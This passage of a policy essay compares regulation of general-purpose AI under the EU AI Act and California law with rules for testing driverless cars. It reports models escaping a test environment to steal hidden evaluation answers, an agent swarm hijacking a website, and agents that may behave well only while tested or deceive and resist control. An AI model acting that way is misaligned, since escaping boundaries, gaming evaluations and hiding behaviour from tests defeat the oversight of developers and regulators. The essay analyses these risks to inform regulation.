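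Pistillo thinks the Act is best read as covering in-house use, with a narrow exception for models that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. To distinguish this from product research, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exception would cover a model trained to study deception in the laboratory, but not one that a company uses to improve its next product. The analogy is loose because AI has no obvious equivalent of the tonne, and some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

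The rules for road tests are much clearer:

| | Driverless car on a Californian road | General-purpose model in a company's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | A permit before the first test | None under the AI Act |
| Supervision | A test driver, until the company earns a driverless permit | Whatever the company chooses |
| If the test goes wrong | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | The Commission can investigate and fine, if the Act applies |

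A car company can also test without a permit on a private track, where a fence keeps the car off public roads. The EU's exemption treats an AI company's test environment like a private track, but nobody outside the company has to check that the environment contains the AI system.

The Act does have something close to a road-test permit for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. To test one in real-world conditions, the provider must write a plan that includes the test's "geographical, population and temporal scope", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the law. This scope is much like an operational design domain for an experiment. The EU could require similar plans for tests in which a general-purpose model might be able to reach the internet. Most laboratory work wouldn't need one, just as most engineering work on a car doesn't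 need a road permit.

### Many copies, and copies that nobody can recall

A car can hurt people only where it is, but an AI agent can act on any computer it can reach, and a company can run thousands of copies of it. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reports that in spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents.

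Copies of an agent can add to the risk without working together. Osogami points out that when many people run the same agent, and its searches are partly random, it becomes more likely that one of them finds an excellent solution, but also that one finds a loophole that breaks an important rule. If one run in a million finds such a loophole, an ordinary user will probably never see it, but a service with five million runs a day would average about five cases daily.

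Vehicle law offers a precedent, since the EU's small-series scheme and US exemptions cap the number of vehicles. An authority could similarly limit how many copies of a new agent a company runs until it has a good record. This is feasible when the company hosts the model on its own computers, because it can then count the copies and shut them down.

Limiting deployment isn't feasible once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run as many copies as they can afford, remove the safeguards and ignore later corrections. Tesla could update almost all its recalled cars because they receive software from Tesla, but a downloaded model needn't receive anything from its developer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that some US lawmakers want developers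 to build in a "kill switch" for suspending their models. It is hard to see how that would work for a model on somebody else's computer.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But the provider of a published model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that removing a model from the European market might not matter if people could still find it online.

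The developer's last chance to reduce the danger from a model with published weights comes before release, when it decides which abilities to train into the model and whether to publish it. The best counterargument is that society can protect the targets instead. Banks can limit transfers and companies can fix their software, and these defences also work against models from countries where local rules don't apply. But they have to cover a huge number of targets. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, according to The Next Web.

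### Models that work against their limits

A geofence works well partly because the car isn't trying to get past it. By contrast, OpenAI's models left their test environment to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation, because the boundary was an obstacle to a good score. Training a model to finish difficult tasks may be enough to cause this behavior, even without any wish for freedom, if the training doesn't also teach it to respect the boundary.

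Training also affects how much regulators can learn from tests. California infers how a car will behave on the road from its test miles and safety case, assuming that the software drives the same way when nobody is checking. Osogami warns that advanced agents may recognise a test and behave harmlessly until it is over. Similarly, before 2015, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions only during official tests, but engineers had deliberately programmed it to do that. An AI model might learn such behaviour in training without its developers intending it.

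One response is to assume that the model will try to escape its limits and to enforce them with separate software that it can't change. This works well for a prescription service with a fixed list of drugs. It is less reliable for a model that is good at finding flaws in software. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* says that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos seems to come from its general skill at understanding and modifying code. A barrier that holds a weak coding agent may therefore fail against a strong one. The strength of a deployment limit thus depends partly on how the developer trained the model, even if the regulator never looks at the training.

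### Regulating uses and deployers

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for concentrating on how people use AI. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also argue that a model often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A persuasive email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and an email filter has a better chance than the model of telling which. They oppose trying to stop powerful models from spreading because they think such efforts would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile.

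The record of cars supports part of this view. Tesla could have confined Autosteer to the roads it was designed for without retraining anything.

But the 2026 hacking incidents began inside AI companies and testing bodies, without a customer misusing a product. Supporters of use-based rules can answer that the company was the user, and that the law should hold it responsible for running a dangerous test carelessly. This answer works well for accidents a company can see and stop, but it doesn't help much when a model's weights are already public or when the harm is too large for a fine to compensate for.

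The EU's high-risk rules are the largest attempt so far to regulate AI by its intended use, but there isn't yet any evidence of how well they work because they aren't in force. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Mondaq compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a general-purpose model to a powerful jet engine that could go into many aircraft. The comparison supports regulating both, since aviation authorities certify engines separately from aircraft.

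### Grading rules by autonomy

Osogami's proposal to limit how many actions an agent takes in a row would apply to agents "regardless of how they are developed". Osogami mainly argues against using training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a measure of danger. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

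Osogami objects that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from computation it does while running, such as trying out many plans before choosing one. Two agents with the same trained model could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Counting this computation wouldn't solve the problem, because it is unclear what counts as one run. An agent can store its results for later, pass them to another agent, or keep learning as it works.

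A limit on autonomy applies to how the agent actually operates, as a car's operational design domain does, so it would also cover a small model connected to powerful tools. However, the evidence that short sequences of actions are safe has to come from watching agents, and Osogami warns that agents may behave differently under test, which makes that evidence less reliable. Short sequences still leave an agent less room to carry out a hidden plan. But the limit is a setting in the software around the model, so anyone running a downloaded model could change it.

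### Missy Cummings's lessons from self-driving

Missy Cummings, the George Mason University engineer who criticised Waymo's use of remote assistance, is a former safety adviser to NHTSA. In 2023 Cummings drew five lessons about AI from self-driving cars in an article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*:

- Human errors in operating a machine give way to human errors in coding it.
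- It is hard to predict how AI will fail.
- Estimating probabilities is not the same as using judgement under uncertainty.
- Maintaining an AI system is as important as creating it.
- AI affects the whole system around it.

Cummings's points about coding and maintenance are reasons to examine a developer's internal processes. If a company chooses unsuitable data or lets its model go out of date, an authority that checks only behaviour won't learn of the mistake until the system behaves badly. Waymo's school-bus violations continued after the company installed its fix, and a review of how it developed and checked that fix might have caught the problem sooner.

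Safety depends partly on the system around the model, which is a reason to regulate deployment. Waymo had too few remote assistants during the power cut, and better training data alone wouldn't have fixed that. A regulator that looked only at the model's development would have missed the shortage.

### Duties on developers

The AI Act puts some duties on the developer of a general-purpose model regardless of how customers use it. Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents. The exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic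 risk.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks that include loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

These rules cover training in more detail than any car regulation does, but they don't specify which data or methods a developer may use. The closest thing to a limit on training is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show compliance. Signatories agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, as Pistillo explains. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and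 Meta didn't sign at all.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, also regulates developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they must assess and manage the risk from using their models internally. The law therefore clearly covers in-house use, which the EU is still arguing about.

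Critics rightly object that thresholds based on training compute are somewhat arbitrary and become outdated as developers get better results from the same amount of calculation. They also rightly object that companies judge their own risks, much as car makers write their own domains. But these are not reasons to free developers of all duties. A threshold only has to identify which companies deserve attention, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, so a company's judgement needn't be final. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk non-profit, told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

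Whether the duties work will depend on the information that reaches the regulator. ITF recommends that car makers report the distance driven and any safety-relevant incidents, including those during testing, and thinks data on near misses may be useful too. AI developers could similarly report each time a model gets past a boundary in testing, along with the number of test runs. This would alert regulators to weak containment before it leads to serious harm, without requiring them to understand the training.

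### Limits on what companies train

Osogami describes an argument by Cohen and colleagues that nobody should develop long-term planning agents, AI systems that could plan far ahead much better than people can. Such an agent might deceive people or resist their control to reach its goal. Testing it in the real world could cause irreversible harm, and an agent that recognised an artificial test could behave well until the test was over. If that is right, there is no safe way to gather the evidence needed to set an operational domain, so the decision whether to build such an agent has to come before training.

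The hardest part of such a ban would be defining what it covers. Customers already use agents that work on tasks for hours, and it isn't obvious at what point planning becomes dangerous. According to Osogami, the only specific criterion that Cohen and colleagues suggest is the amount of computing used in training, which has the weaknesses already described. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue. Supporters of a ban can answer that a rough line is better than none when the possible harm is permanent, and that an agreement is more practical because a few large companies do most of the training at this scale.

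A milder option is to require developers to disclose what they train a model to do. Annex XI of the AI Act already includes a version of this. The technical documentation for a general-purpose model has to cover what the developer designed the model to optimise for, and the AI Office can ask to see it. An official could therefore find out that a company had rewarded its agents for finishing tasks without penalising them for crossing boundaries. The Act doesn't prohibit such training, so the Commission would have to object to the resulting risk instead.
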